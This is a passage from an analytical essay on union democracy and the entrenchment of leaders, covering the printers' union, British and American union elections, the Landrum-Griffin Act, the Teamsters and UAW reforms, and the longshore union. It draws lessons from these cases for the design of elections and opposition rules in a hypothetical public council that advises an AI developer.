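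This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that small locals gave the opposition little support, since merging them should have helped it. One possible explanation is that merging locals doesn't make their members know each other. If a merged local joins printers from six towns who never meet, for example, it can have as many members as a big-city local without the friendships that made opposition possible there.

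The trade was also collapsing. *The Decline of the Printers Union*, an article by the far-left group Bolshevik Tendency (2020), blames automation, the growth of newspaper chains, agreements that let rival papers share a printing plant, and the union's own leaders. As jobs disappeared, defeated officers had less to return to, and members had more reason to fight one another. The typographers had high status but were losing security, while the mailers had lower status and safer jobs. According to Strauss, the split between them did much to weaken the union and its democracy.

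Even so, members kept some power. Strauss lists the printers among the unions whose sitting leaders had recently lost elections. In August 1985 the printers rejected a merger with the Teamsters by 34,234 votes to 17,547, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Typographers Reject Teamsters Merger*. The Communications Workers of America, a much larger union, absorbed them soon afterwards. "Oligarchy" may be too strong a word for a union whose members could still vote out leaders and reject a merger, but their votes did not preserve the conditions that had made the union unusual.

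### What one unusual union can prove

A single democratic union is enough to refute a law that is supposed to cover every large organisation, but it is much weaker evidence about what makes a union democratic. AcaWiki's summary of the 1956 book lists six groups of causes, from the history of the industry to the printers' culture, and notes that the analysis mostly compared two factors at a time, so it could not estimate how much each one contributed. The printers had small pay gaps, self-governing locals, close friendships and two parties at the same time, so a founder who can copy only two of these can't tell from the book which two to choose.

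Comparing the shops helps with some questions, such as how involvement varied with shop size. But every shop belonged to a union with two parties, so the survey could not show what difference the parties made. Davis (1979) concludes in *A Decision-Making Approach to Trade Union Democracy* that a study of one union, however thorough, can't support general claims.

The union's decline is some evidence for the 1956 explanation, since its democracy weakened after several of its supports did. But the supports weakened at about the same time, so it is still hard to separate their effects. Parties, at least, don't seem essential, because Levi and colleagues found that the West Coast longshore union stayed democratic without them.

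Lasting parties are also very rare. By the strict definition in the 1956 book, Strauss knew of only one other case, a 13,000-member branch of the Australian ironworkers' union at Port Kembla. Anyone setting up an AI council should therefore look for arrangements that help opposition in more ordinary organisations.

### Close elections in Britain and the United States

J. David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner looked for such arrangements in 51 American and 31 British unions. Their book, *Comparative Union Democracy* (1975), argues that an organisation's formal structure can hold back oligarchy by making its full-time officers compete for higher office. Much depends on independent power centres, which are offices, branches or boards inside the organisation that the top leaders do not control and from which someone can challenge them.

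Opposition succeeded in different ways in American and British unions. Warner and Edelstein (1973) report in *Factions in British and American Unions* that five of the American unions defeated a top officer between 1949 and 1966, and another five defeated a second-ranking one. In Britain, 15 of the 31 unions gave their top officers permanent posts. Of the other 16, one defeated its top officer and another its second-ranking officer. But when a top post fell vacant, British members nearly always had a choice of candidates, and the races were closer than in America. Warner and Edelstein compare the American pattern to an "occasional revolution" and the British one to fairly regular competition.

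The British Engineering union and the British Mineworkers were among the most competitive unions. When a top post was vacant, the runner-up typically won 77 votes for every 100 that went to the winner in the Engineers, and 79 in the Mineworkers (Edelstein, 1994, *Modelling Union Democracy*). In a two-candidate race, either ratio would give the loser about 44% of the vote.

Edelstein traces this to how both unions arranged their offices. Each had a president and a general secretary of roughly equal power, and several officers of equal rank at most levels below them, so there was no obvious successor. Because regions elected most full-time officers, the national leaders could not easily punish an officer who stood against them. Losing also did not end a career, as half of the winners in each union since 1945 had previously lost a race for a top post.

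The voting systems also prevented the leadership's candidate from winning just because the opposition split its vote. In a simple count, a loyal candidate facing four critics of the leadership could win with 30% of the vote. The Engineers held a second ballot between the top two candidates. The Mineworkers had members rank the candidates, then eliminated the weakest one at a time and transferred those votes to the voters' next choices until someone had a majority.

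In the wider comparison, Edelstein and Warner found closer races for top posts in unions that elected their executive boards by district and had many "lay" board members, who served part-time and had jobs outside the union. One faction may win every seat when all members vote for the whole board, but district elections let a critic win a seat by being popular in one district. Edelstein and Warner also thought that having several separately elected officers, such as a president and a treasurer, helped opposition.

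Edelstein later doubted lay boards, writing in 1994 that a part-time board with a full-time leader had not ensured democracy. The British railwaymen's union tried to avoid this problem by electing ordinary members to serve on its executive, in effect full-time, for three years, after which they had to step down, but the general secretary still usually got his way. An AI council with part-time members and a full-time director would also risk being dominated by its director.

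These findings are correlations, and the British ones come from only 31 unions, so Edelstein and Warner relied mainly on simple correlations between one feature of a union and one measure of opposition. If unions with district elections also tended to have weak presidents, a correlation between district elections and opposition could be due to the weak presidents instead.

A close election is also an imperfect sign of democracy. Between 1943 and 1967, only 8 to 12% of the Engineers voted in contests for vacant top posts. The second ballot was often between a right-wing Labour candidate and a Communist. Each had a well-organised minority behind him, and together they had often won less than half of the first vote. The final count could be close even though most members had not voted for either of them.

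Rules about who may stand can narrow the choice before anyone votes. Davis cites a study of the British Transport and General Workers' Union in which only 6% of members met the qualifications for office. Lopsided or uncontested elections, on the other hand, can make an organisation look less competitive than it is. In six of eight Australian union branches that Davis examined, every official had just won unopposed, but one of the eight had recently held fierce contests for the unpaid seats on its council. Someone judging an AI council should look at turnout, who may stand, and contests below the top post, as well as the winner's margin.

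### Cliques, factions, insurgents and parties

Opponents can start from independent power centres, but they still have to organise. Strauss distinguishes four kinds of group, from least to most established.

| Group | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | A few people, often all leaders, who cooperate informally and may soon change sides | The rival camps on the Auto Workers' board |
| Faction | An organised group with public aims, and often a name and officers | Women's and Black caucuses in many American unions |
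| Insurgent movement | Members who campaign against the whole leadership as corrupt or unresponsive | Teamsters for a Democratic Union |
| Party | A permanent organisation that runs candidates and accepts its rivals as legitimate | The two parties in the printers' union |

Cliques can compete hard without making leaders more responsive. Suppose a council's two vice-chairs both want to be the next chair. They offer other members places on committees, one gets 13 promises of support, and the other withdraws in return for running the research budget. Neither has any reason to ask the constituency what it wants, because its votes will not decide who becomes chair. The Auto Workers' board likewise settled its disputes over the presidency before the convention voted.

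A faction has to recruit people outside the leadership, so it has a reason to look for complaints that the leaders have missed. In one local branch of an American car workers' union, night-shift workers supplied the votes that removed an officer who had been calling meetings during their shift. Warner and Edelstein think that factions usually achieve more by drawing attention to grievances and changing a union's demands than by replacing its leaders.

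Insurgent movements in unions tend to appear when members can't change the leadership through ordinary politics, and the fights are often bitter. Joseph Yablonski ran for president of the American Mineworkers in 1969, lost, alleged fraud, and was murdered that December. Studies that Strauss reviews suggest insurgents do best when the union is already in difficulty and they oppose management as well as their own leaders. They also need a democratic organisation of their own and aims that appeal to the whole union. Many movements fail anyway, because their leaders are inexperienced, quarrel or burn out.

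Parties make a change of leaders much less traumatic, since neither side is trying to destroy the other. But an AI council will probably not have parties, because they take years to develop and most of the council's constituents will never meet. Factions are a more realistic aim. A faction of radiologists on a council for the general public would always be outvoted, but radiologists, farmers and parents might all join a group that wanted developers to publish how often their models make mistakes.

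### Rules that protect opponents

The 24-member council, which has 60,000 constituents, already has a reserved research budget and a channel that its leaders don't control. The following rules would help its opponents stay organised between elections.

Any three members should be able to write a minority report. The council would publish it in the same document as the majority's recommendation and send both to the developer on the same day. If eight members signed, the developer would have to answer it under the sample reply rule. The signatories should state what they expect to go wrong. For example, if a 17–7 majority wants the model to refuse all requests for political speeches, the seven might predict that it will also refuse to help pupils with history essays. A year later, anyone could check the prediction against the tests in the public log, and voters would have some evidence about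 whose judgement to trust.

Opponents also need a lasting way to reach their supporters. Any group with 300 supporters could register a name and a spokesperson, and the outside company that holds the mailing list would invite every constituent to follow it. The group could then write to its followers without collecting signatures each time. Before an election, the company would send all candidates' statements to everybody in a single message. The Engineers used to print booklets of candidates' statements for only a tenth to a fifth of the members, and banned all campaign leaflets except handwritten ones. Edelstein says some of the statements were misleading and open campaigning could have exposed this. Candidates should therefore also be able to send one reply each.

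Registered groups will need a little money. If the council set aside 2% of its $6 million budget, six groups could each have $20,000 a year for meetings, translation or a part-time organiser. A fixed formula should divide the money, because a chair who could vary the amounts could reward friendly groups. She might also encourage her allies to register a group that only pretends to oppose her. Such a group would be easier to spot if every group had to publish its accounts and the names of its officers.

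The accounts would also reveal outside money. In Britain, a body called Industrial Research and Information Services published attacks on union candidates it considered Communists or their allies. Warner and Edelstein cite a 1969 report that the body was receiving money from industry through another organisation, Common Cause. A developer could pay for a friendly faction in the same way on a council that regulates its models, so groups should have to refuse money from developers and their investors.

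The last protection is to fill seats in separate ways. Constituents might elect 12 of the 24 members, a lottery might choose six, and patients' groups, unions and similar organisations might choose the other six. A chair who wanted a loyal council would then have to win over voters and several independent organisations, and could not influence the lottery. Constituents could also elect the chair and the treasurer separately, and the two could have equal rank and a small staff each.

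The voting method can determine whether an opposition group wins any of the elected seats. Suppose eight seats are open, 60% of voters support the chair's allies and 40% support a rival group. If everyone casts eight votes, the allies can win all eight seats. Electing one member from each of eight districts would help the rivals only if their supporters were concentrated in some of them. If voters rank the candidates and the count is proportional, a candidate needs about a ninth of the vote to win, so the allies would win five seats and the rivals three, wherever their supporters lived.

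Selecting members by separate routes can slow decisions and make it harder to tell whom to blame for a bad one. Members chosen by lottery may know nobody and follow whoever is friendliest in the first week, so every registered group should have a chance to brief them.

### Whether factions paralyse an organisation

Many union leaders would regard these rules as dangerous. Philip Taft, a historian of American labour, wrote in 1956 that "Mutually warring factions are a luxury most unions can not afford." A union has to call strikes and hold out until it wins, which is hard if half its leaders tell the members that the other half have sold them out. Factions can also bore people. John Anderson found in a study of union locals that factionalism reduced attendance at meetings, and Strauss notes that many activists enjoy petty fights that don't interest anyone else.

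Strauss accepts that democracy can be disorderly but thinks that, in the long run, unions are in more danger of becoming inefficient and corrupt. Labor Notes' *Democracy Is Power* compares two contracts the Teamsters negotiated with the delivery company UPS, in 1987 and 1990. Both times, the same group led the union, UPS was financially healthy, and there was no strike. But by 1990 the government had forced the union to let members vote for its national officers, and the campaign was well under way when the union won a substantially better contract. Labor Notes campaigns for union democracy, and two contracts can't rule out other causes, but the election campaign evidently didn't prevent the union from getting a good deal.

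Suppressing factions doesn't remove the disagreement. Warner and Edelstein suggest that people who can't organise inside a body may leave and form a rival one. On an AI council, a group of disabled users who kept losing votes might set up their own council, and the developer could then choose which to consult.

An AI council can tolerate open disagreement more easily than a union can, because it doesn't have to keep members united during a strike. If the public is divided over whether a model should flirt with adult users, a report that shows the division is more accurate than one that hides it. A developer might use the division as an excuse to do nothing, but under the sample reply rule it would still have to give its own reasons for refusing.

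The council still needs to reach decisions on time, so a majority vote should settle each recommendation on a fixed date, and a minority report should not delay it. Under these rules, opponents can publish, campaign and try to win the next election, but three dissenting members can't stop the other 21 from acting.

### Years of unanimous votes

If opposition is failing, the council's votes may be unanimous year after year. Suppose each of the 24 members independently disagreed with one proposal in ten. All 24 would support a given proposal only about 8% of the time (0.9^24), or about four of the 50 proposals in a year. Real members persuade one another, so the actual number of unanimous votes should be higher, but a year in which all 50 were unanimous would need an explanation.

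A council may have a good reason for voting unanimously. Strauss warns that when a union convention looks unanimous in public, delegates may already have argued and compromised in committees, bars and back rooms. If council members are doing the same, their compromises should be visible in the council's drafts. A proposal might begin as a ban on political adverts, meet objections from five members, and pass 24–0 as a rule that the model must label them. If the director's first drafts pass unchanged and without a recorded objection, the members are probably not bargaining.

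The annual survey of constituents is another check. If constituents split 55 to 45 on ten questions and the council voted 24–0 on all of them, nobody on the council was speaking for the 45%. A run of 23–1 votes with the same dissenter should cause almost as much concern, especially if she has never found two colleagues willing to sign a minority report.

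## Electing leaders directly and enforcing the rules from outside

Even when opponents can publish and campaign, their chances of winning an election depend on who votes and who counts the votes. Most American unions choose their president at a convention of delegates elected by local branches. The main alternative is a vote of all members, usually by post.

### Conventions and votes of all members

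Incumbent leaders can influence delegates more easily than ordinary members, because there are far fewer delegates and the leaders have more to offer each one. Many delegates are local officers who need the national union's help with a strike or would like a job on its staff. In a roll-call vote, the president can see whom they supported. In 1986, delegates to the Teamsters' convention re-elected Jackie Presser as president by 1,729 votes to 24, days after a grand jury indicted him on racketeering and embezzlement charges.

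The same union's 1991 election allows a rare comparison between delegates and members. Delegates nominated candidates in June, and members chose among them in December. Ron Carey, who led a local in New York, had the support of about 15% of the delegates but won the presidency with 48% of the members' votes against two rivals from the old leadership. Some members may have changed their minds after June, and the 28% or so who voted may not have been typical, but the gap is very large.

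The case for conventions is that they strengthen the locals. A delegate can question the candidates in person and trade her local's support for something its members need. When she gets home, her workmates can ask why she voted as she did. A member with a postal ballot may know only the candidates' names and what is in their leaflets, which favours a well-known incumbent. A president elected by all the members may also feel entitled to overrule local officers.

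But a union can have strong locals without electing its national officers at a convention. The printers' locals largely governed themselves, and the union's members elected the national officers directly.

The same trade-off would apply to an AI council whose chair was chosen by delegates from 50 city groups. If the director appointed the groups' organisers, she would in effect be choosing the voters. But delegates from patients' groups and unions with their own money might judge the candidates better than 60,000 scattered constituents could.

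A vote of all members may make little difference, as with the compulsory postal ballots in Britain and Australia, and incumbents can also control it. The American Mineworkers elected their president this way in 1969, and the insurgent Joseph Yablonski lost an election run by the officers he was trying to remove. Only the federal government could get the result overturned.

### The Landrum-Griffin Act

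The government had that power under the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959, usually called the Landrum-Griffin Act. Congress passed it after Senate hearings into union corruption.

| Subject | What the Act requires | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Members' rights | Equal rights to nominate, vote, speak and meet, and a fair hearing before most kinds of discipline | The member, who may first have to spend up to four months on internal appeals |
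| Elections | A vote at least every three years in locals and every five years in national unions | The Secretary of Labor, after the election |
| Secret ballots | A secret ballot of members, or, for national officers, a convention whose delegates members chose by secret ballot | The Secretary of Labor, after the election |
| Campaigns | The union must send out candidates' literature at their expense, and no union or employer money may support a candidate | A candidate, if the union refuses to send literature; otherwise the Secretary of Labor |

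A union member who thinks an election was unfair must first complain within the union. If she loses, or gets no final answer within three months, she has one month to complain to the Secretary of Labor, whose staff investigate. If they find a probable violation, the Secretary sues the union. If a judge decides that the violation may have affected the result, the judge voids the election and orders a new one, which the Labor Department supervises. The declared winner usually stays in office in the meantime.

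Yablonski had asked the department to investigate before the vote, but it waited until the election was over. It investigated and sued after his murder, and a judge voided the election in 1972. The miners got a fair election under the Act that December, three years after the first one, and the reform candidate, Arnold Miller, defeated the incumbent, Tony Boyle. A jury later convicted Boyle of ordering Yablonski's murder.

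A successful election challenge can come too late to do much good. Jerry Tucker, a staff member of the United Auto Workers (UAW), ran for regional director in 1986 and lost by less than a fifth of a vote. Margins that small were possible because delegates cast fractional votes based on the size of their locals. The Labor Department took up his complaint, and he won the rerun in 1988, but he served only about nine months before the next convention voted him out.

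The Act has been more useful against rules that stop members from running for office. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a New York hotel workers' rule that reserved the main offices for people who had held union office before, which excluded 93% of the members. In 1977 it rejected a Steelworkers local's requirement that candidates attend half the meetings over three years, which only 23 of about 660 members had met. An AI council should count how many people a similar rule would exclude before adopting it, because rules that look reasonable can exclude most members.

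Courts have left gaps in the protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a newly elected union president could dismiss appointed staff who had campaigned for his opponent, although they kept their rights as members. A union employee may therefore have good reason to keep quiet, even in a union that follows the law. In 1975 the Court held that a member could challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue, but that judges should normally consider only whether the stated reasons were rational, so the Secretary has to explain the decision but very rarely has to change it.

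It is hard to measure what the Act achieved because it applied to all the unions it covered at the same time, leaving no comparison group. It has given determined challengers a route to a new election, and it may have deterred abuses that nobody recorded. But 27 years after Congress passed it, delegates at the Teamsters' convention voted 1,729 to 24 for the sitting president. Choosing the president at a convention satisfied the Act's election rules, even though nobody had a serious chance of defeating him there.

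### The Teamsters after 1989

In 1988 federal prosecutors sued the Teamsters' leaders under a law against racketeering, alleging that organised crime had corrupted the union. The two sides settled in March 1989 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. It gave members a direct vote for their top officers. It also had the court appoint three officials, one to run the elections, one to investigate corruption and one to rule on disciplinary charges.

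Teamsters for a Democratic Union, the insurgent movement founded in 1976, had urged the government to give members the vote rather than run the union itself. Its support helped Carey win in 1991. He was re-elected in 1996 with 52% of the vote against James P. Hoffa, Jimmy Hoffa's son.

In 1997 the elections official overturned that result because Carey's campaign had benefited from an illegal scheme. Aides had arranged for the union to give money to political groups in return for donations to his campaign. The official then stepped down over her ties to a small political party that might have received Teamsters money. A former federal judge replaced her and barred Carey from the rerun. Hoffa won it in 1998 and led the union until 2022. In 2001 a jury acquitted Carey of lying about the scheme.

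The reformers lost their president, but the episode is good evidence that the enforcers were not simply working for them. It also shows the value of having a replacement ready when an enforcer has a conflict of interest.

Direct elections sometimes produced close races afterwards. Hoffa won by only about 52% to 48% in 2016. Two years later, 54% of those voting at the delivery company UPS rejected a proposed contract, but the leaders approved it anyway. Fewer than half of the eligible members had voted, and in that case the union's rules required a two-thirds majority to reject a deal. Delegates abolished the two-thirds requirement in 2021. That same year, Sean O'Brien won the presidency with the movement's support and about two-thirds of the vote, on a turnout of about 14%, half the 1991 level.

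The Teamsters (2026) announced that O'Brien and his running mate, Fred Zuckerman, had won another five-year term in June 2026. In earlier contests, officials counted members' ballots in the autumn or winter, so a June result suggests that no rival slate won the support of at least 5% of convention delegates, which candidates need to reach the ballot. Members have no choice in a direct election if only one candidate can qualify.

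### The Auto Workers' referendum

In 1947, allies of the UAW's president, Walter Reuther, won control of its executive board. Their group, later called the Administration Caucus, ran the union, and every president for more than seventy years came from it.

The caucus lost control of the union after a corruption scandal. Some officials had taken money from Fiat Chrysler through a training centre for workers, and others had spent members' dues on villas, golf and cigars. Fanger (2026) reports in *The War on the UAW* that prosecutors won convictions against more than a dozen union officials and three company executives. Barofsky notes in *Monitor's Referendum Report* that convention delegates had elected several of the convicted officials, including two former presidents. The convention had neither exposed the corruption nor removed the people responsible, though this doesn't prove that ordinary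 members would have chosen more honest leaders.

The union and the government reached a settlement in December 2020, and a court approved it the following month. The settlement required a referendum on direct elections and a court-appointed monitor for six years. The court chose Neil Barofsky, a lawyer at Jenner & Block.

Before the election, Barofsky's office had to work out how to reach the voters. The union had no reliable central mailing list, because it depended on locals to send in their records and some had never kept addresses electronically. It had email addresses for only 41,320 people, about 4% of those on the list. About 91,000 postcards from a test mailing in August 2021 came back as undeliverable. Anyone who hopes to challenge the leaders of a large body will have the same problem if nobody keeps its membership list up to date between elections.

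Both sides of the referendum could send messages to members through an outside election company, which did not give them members' addresses. Forty-nine people and groups registered to do so. One of them, the reform group Unite All Workers for Democracy, sent the only physical mailing, to 76,511 members. No member of the executive board took part in the monitor's public forum, and the union declined to post a recording of it on its website.

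Members approved direct elections with 89,615 of 140,586 votes, or 63.7%. In late 2022, they voted for their top officers for the first time. The presidential race went to a run-off between Shawn Fain, a reform candidate, and Ray Curry, whom the executive board had appointed president mid-term in 2021. Fain took office in March 2023 with a lead of 483 votes out of about 138,000. That autumn, he led a successful strike against the three big Detroit carmakers.

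Shawn Fain won a second term as UAW president in October 2026 against five opponents. Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026) reports that he took 68% of the vote, while his nearest rival, Vice President Rich Boyer, took 14%.

Turnout estimates differ mainly because sources use different numbers of eligible voters. Labor Notes puts turnout at a little over 10% of a million active and retired members. The World Socialist Web Site, which favoured another candidate, puts it at 8.9% of about 1.1 million in *UAW election debacle* (2026). Its count of 98,029 ballots comes from the monitor's tally sheets and would be slightly below 10% even of a million eligible voters. The table uses the official 2021 roll of 1,031,655 for every vote, so the later percentages are approximate.

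| Vote | Votes or ballots counted | Turnout | Votes for the winner | Winner's share of everyone eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 2021 | 140,586 | 13.6% | 89,615 | 8.7% |
| Presidential run-off, 2023 | About 138,000 | 13.4% | About 69,000 | 6.7% |
| Presidential election, 2026 | 98,029 | 9.5% | 66,166 | 6.4% |

Fain's landslide in 2026 thus came from a slightly smaller share of eligible voters than his narrow win in 2023. Low turnout alone is a poor test of oligarchy, and 66,166 voters are still far more than the thousand or so delegates who used to choose the president. But low turnout gives small organised groups more power in a close race. The World Socialist Web Site objects that Fain's total includes the votes of thousands of officials and staff whose positions depend on the leadership. These officials and staff could not have produced his lead of more than 50,000 in 2026,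 but a few hundred of them could have decided the 2023 election.

Most voters whom Labor Notes interviewed cared about the contracts the union had won under Fain, and few cared about disputes at headquarters. Many had an opinion of his work because it had changed their pay. The people an AI council represents may have no such evidence about its chair, which would make a postal vote among them much less informative.

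Direct elections ended the Administration Caucus's monopoly but did not spread power evenly. Fain's slate won 13 of the 14 seats on the new board. Feeley (2026), in *UAW*, notes that the slate included longtime members of the caucus, so some of the old leaders stayed in power by joining the new ones. The reform group that had campaigned for the referendum dissolved in 2025 after an internal split.

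The convention also kept some of its influence. Its delegates still nominate the candidates, although any delegate could run in 2026 without collecting signatures, according to Labor Notes' *UAW Members Voting for International Officers* (2026). Delegates can also fill vacancies. In January, the UAW (2026) announced that a special convention of delegates had chosen Jimmy Lakeman to replace a regional director who had resigned. Lakeman therefore entered the October election as the incumbent, and he won. A council that wants voters to choose all its leaders has to fill mid-term vacancies by direct election too.

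### The dispute between Fain and the monitor

Barofsky's office also ran the 2026 election, in which Fain, its most prominent target, was a candidate. The conflict began in 2024, when Fain took assignments away from the secretary-treasurer, Margaret Mock, and removed Boyer from the department that deals with Stellantis, the company that now owns Chrysler. Both had run on his slate in 2022, and both kept their elected offices. Mock said he was punishing her for refusing to approve improper spending, according to Wayne State University's *Latest UAW probe reveals not all is harmony among UAW leadership*.

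Barofsky (2025) told the court in *Twelfth Status Report* that Fain's action against Mock was unjustified. A later filing accused Fain and his office of deliberately making false charges about Mock's handling of the union's investments (Bloomberg Government, *UAW Head Falsely Accused Official of Wrongdoing, Filing Says*, 2026). On 25 June 2026, Barofsky reported that none of Fain's seven stated reasons justified removing Boyer. He concluded that the removal was part of "a recurring pattern of retaliation", as quoted in the Miami Herald. Hall and Eckert (2026) reported for Reuters, in *DOJ investigating allegations around UAW President Shawn Fain*, that a grand jury was investigating matters in the monitor's reports, including claims that Fain had acted improperly to benefit his fiancée.

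Fain denies the findings and has called the allegations "bogus". He says he removed Boyer for making concessions to Stellantis and failing to enforce the contract, and accuses Barofsky of a political grudge. In December 2023, after the union called for a ceasefire in Gaza, Barofsky phoned Fain to object. Brooks (2026), in *Shawn Fain's Slate Has Swept the UAW Elections*, says Barofsky later denied describing the call as personal, and that a recording proved him wrong. Brooks was Fain's chief of staff, and the monitor has accused him of retaliation too, so he has an interest in the outcome.

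The monitor may have resented Fain's politics and still been right about Boyer. The Boyer report appeared eight weeks before ballots went out. Voters had an interest in knowing what the monitor had found, but Fain had little time to get an independent ruling on it. The monitor did not stop Fain from running, and later announced his victory.

The same office protected other candidates. UAW Monitor's *UAW International Officer Elections* describes an order on 1 September 2026 to David Green, a regional director. The monitor had found that Green pressed his staff not to support his opponent, and that his office monitored their loyalties and tied professional opportunities to support for his campaign. The order required him to stop. In another case, a union organiser accepted a two-year suspension and a lifetime ban on running for union office after posting an image of a presidential candidate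 bound and gagged at gunpoint.

Green won his election the following month, according to the union's *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election* (Mayhugh, 2026). An order to stop threatening staff can protect them from further threats, but it can't show how many staff would have campaigned for his opponent without the threats.

Whoever runs an election is also badly placed to judge complaints about it. Will Lehman, a factory worker who lost the 2022 race for UAW president, protested that the union had failed to tell members about the vote. The World Socialist Web Site (2023) reported that the monitor, who had supervised the election, rejected his protest. The court could at least demand an explanation. In June 2023 the judge asked for more information about the protests, and the UAW Monitor filed a further report a month later.

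Outside enforcement is also expensive. Fanger reports that Jenner & Block billed the union more than $25 million between 2021 and 2025, or roughly $5 million a year. That would take up most of the $6 million budget of the council in the earlier example.

The UAW already had a cheaper outside body, the Public Review Board, set up in 1957. Its members come from outside the union and can overrule union officers when a member appeals. But the board existed throughout the years of corruption. An appeals body acts only when someone brings a case, and members can't appeal against embezzlement they don't know about. It can protect dissenters from unfair discipline, but someone else has to examine the accounts.

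### When reform movements succeed

Courts gave Teamsters and auto workers new voting rights, but unions have sometimes changed without a court order. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman's *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000) uses interviews with organisers and staff to compare Northern California locals of three unions, whose members included hotel, shop and public service workers. Some locals had thoroughly changed their aims and tactics, while others had changed little. The first group had moved from mainly serving existing members to recruiting new ones, often through street protests and pressure on employers.

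Three conditions set these locals apart. A political crisis, such as a failed strike or a scandal, had brought in new leaders. Some of the new leaders or staff had been activists in other movements, so they knew different ways of working and saw the unions' decline as a reason to change. The national union also supported the change with money, training or pressure.

The study is good evidence that the shift of aims Michels described can be reversed. It is much weaker evidence about entrenchment, because it did not focus on whether members could remove their leaders. In some locals the crisis ended when the national union took over and installed new people, which can revive a local without giving its members more control. The sample was also small and came from one region, and organisers who led a change may overrate their part in it.

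The Teamsters and the UAW had a crisis and outside help too, but they also had organised members who were ready to use the opportunity. Teamsters for a Democratic Union had spent 15 years building support before Carey won. The UAW reform group was only two years old at the time of the referendum, but it could pay for a mailing, and a year later it had candidates to support. Tucker's movement in the 1980s had energetic members and one successful lawsuit, but it had no direct vote, and the convention defeated it.

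An AI council might face a crisis if people discovered that its chair had let the developer edit a critical report. Many constituents would be angry for a week or two. Unless a registered group had a spokesperson, a list of followers and someone willing to stand for election, the chair could apologise and wait for them to lose interest. An outside enforcer could order an election but couldn't provide a candidate to run against the chair.

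### Who could order a rerun

Landrum-Griffin covers labour organisations, and no similar statute protects people who take part in a council on AI. If the council's staff lost a challenger's nomination papers, she might be able to complain only to those same staff. The council's founders therefore have to create a right of appeal themselves.

One way to have election rules enforced from outside is to set the council up as a non-profit corporation and make its constituents legal members. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, legal members can ask a court to rule on an election of directors, and the court can order a new election. Many non-profits call their supporters "members" without making them legal members, and those supporters generally can't use this procedure. So founders have reason to check with particular care that the council's governing documents grant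 constituents legal membership.

Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most complaints, so the charter should also provide for an appeals panel. The council could choose one panelist, the registered opposition groups another, and an arbitration organisation the third. The developer would not choose any of them, but it would agree by contract to treat the panel's rulings as final unless a court overturned them. Without that contract, it could keep dealing with a friendly chair after the panel had voided her election.

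Separating the jobs that the UAW monitor combined would avoid some of his difficulties.

| Job | Who does it | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list, send messages and count votes | An outside election company | The appeals panel |
| Investigate complaints against officers | An investigator whom the panel hires for each case | The panel, after hearing the accused officer |
| Rule on election protests and order reruns | The appeals panel | A court |
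| Check the panel's conduct and costs | An outside auditor, who reports to all constituents every year | The constituents, who can vote to replace the panel |

The panel also needs a standard for deciding when to order a rerun. Barofsky compared the number of people each violation reached with the margin of victory. In the referendum, a local official improperly emailed about 135 people in support of direct elections. Direct elections won by 38,644 votes, so the result stood. Suppose a council candidate wins by 200 votes after the staff use the official list to endorse her. If they wrote to 80 constituents, she would still have won by 40 votes without the endorsement, even if it had switched all 80 votes. If they wrote to 5,000, the panel should order a rerun.

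This arithmetic doesn't work when the violation keeps people from running. Suppose the director tells three members that they will lose their research posts if they run against the chair. If the chair is then unopposed, there is no margin to compare. The panel should then reopen nominations, even if nobody can show that a challenger would have won.

Complaints about nominations and mailing lists need an answer before voting starts, perhaps within ten days. After the vote, the panel could have 60 days to resolve protests, and any rerun could follow within another 60. On a council with three-year terms, a wrongly declared winner would then serve for about four months, compared with about two years for Tucker's opponent.

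The charter should also limit how an investigator can affect an election. Withholding all findings until after the vote would protect guilty candidates, but publishing them the day before would give an innocent candidate no chance to answer. A reasonable compromise is to publish no new findings in the last 30 days before the vote unless they concern the election itself. Findings published in the two months before that should go to voters in the same message as the accused candidate's reply.

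The panel should also publish every protest with its decision and reasons, and record whether the complaint came from an incumbent or a challenger, so that others can judge whether it is fair. If it upheld six of eight protests by incumbents and none of 15 by challengers, the auditor should read all 23 decisions to see whether the panel was biased or the challengers might have had weaker cases. It would also be worrying if a council with 60,000 constituents had received no protests in ten years. The auditor could test the procedure by asking several defeated candidates whether they knew how to file a protest and what they thought would happen to them if they did.

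## Setting pay, terms and recall

An appeals panel can order a new election, but it can't stop an officer from wanting to keep her post. How hard she fights for it will depend partly on what it pays, how long the rules let her stay and what job she would go back to. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), whose core members load and unload ships on the American West Coast, has unusual rules on all three. Levi and colleagues chose to study the union because it had stayed democratic without permanent parties.

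### The longshore union's rules

Before 1934, West Coast dockworkers had to plead for work each day, and the men who did the hiring often took bribes. A strike that year won them a union-controlled hiring hall that shared out the work. In 1937, most of the West Coast locals, led by Harry Bridges, left their old union and founded the ILWU.

| Subject | Rule or custom |
|---|---|
| Pay | The constitution keeps national officers' pay in line with members' pay |
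| Life after office | Defeated officers customarily go back to work on the docks |
| Recall | A petition from 15% of members triggers a vote on removing an officer |
| Contracts and strikes | Members decide by secret ballot, with one vote each |
| Terms | Each local sets its own. San Francisco's full-time officers serve two years and then take a year off, while Seattle has no limit |

Brian McWilliams, the union's president, lost re-election in 2000 and went back to work on the docks. A president who may work there again in a few years has good reason to care about the conditions.

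Officers' salaries now follow the average percentage rise in basic pay in three of the ILWU's main industries, according to *Policies adopted 39th International Convention*, from the union's Hawaii local, Local 142. Officers therefore gain when they win higher pay for members. But equal percentage raises widen any existing gap in dollars. If an officer starts on $120,000 and members on $60,000, and both get 3% a year, the gap will grow from $60,000 to about $81,000 in ten years.

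Such rules were rare. *Union Constitution Provisions* (Cohany and Phillips, 1958), a survey for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covered the constitutions of 111 unions that together had about 96% of American union members. Only four tied the president's salary to members' earnings, and none limited the number of terms a president could serve. The printers, known for their small pay gaps, were one of the four, but their formula gave the president three times the members' average wage. The longshore union was not among the four, so its constitution may not have contained a formula at the time.

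### Turnout on and off the docks

Levi and colleagues collected the results of the union's presidential elections from 1945 to 2000. Turnout among longshore members settled at around 45% in quiet periods. It averaged 67.6% in tense periods, such as the government's hunt for Communists on the docks, the long strike of 1971, and the closely fought elections of the 1990s. Turnout peaked at 78.5% in 1977, when members chose Bridges's successor.

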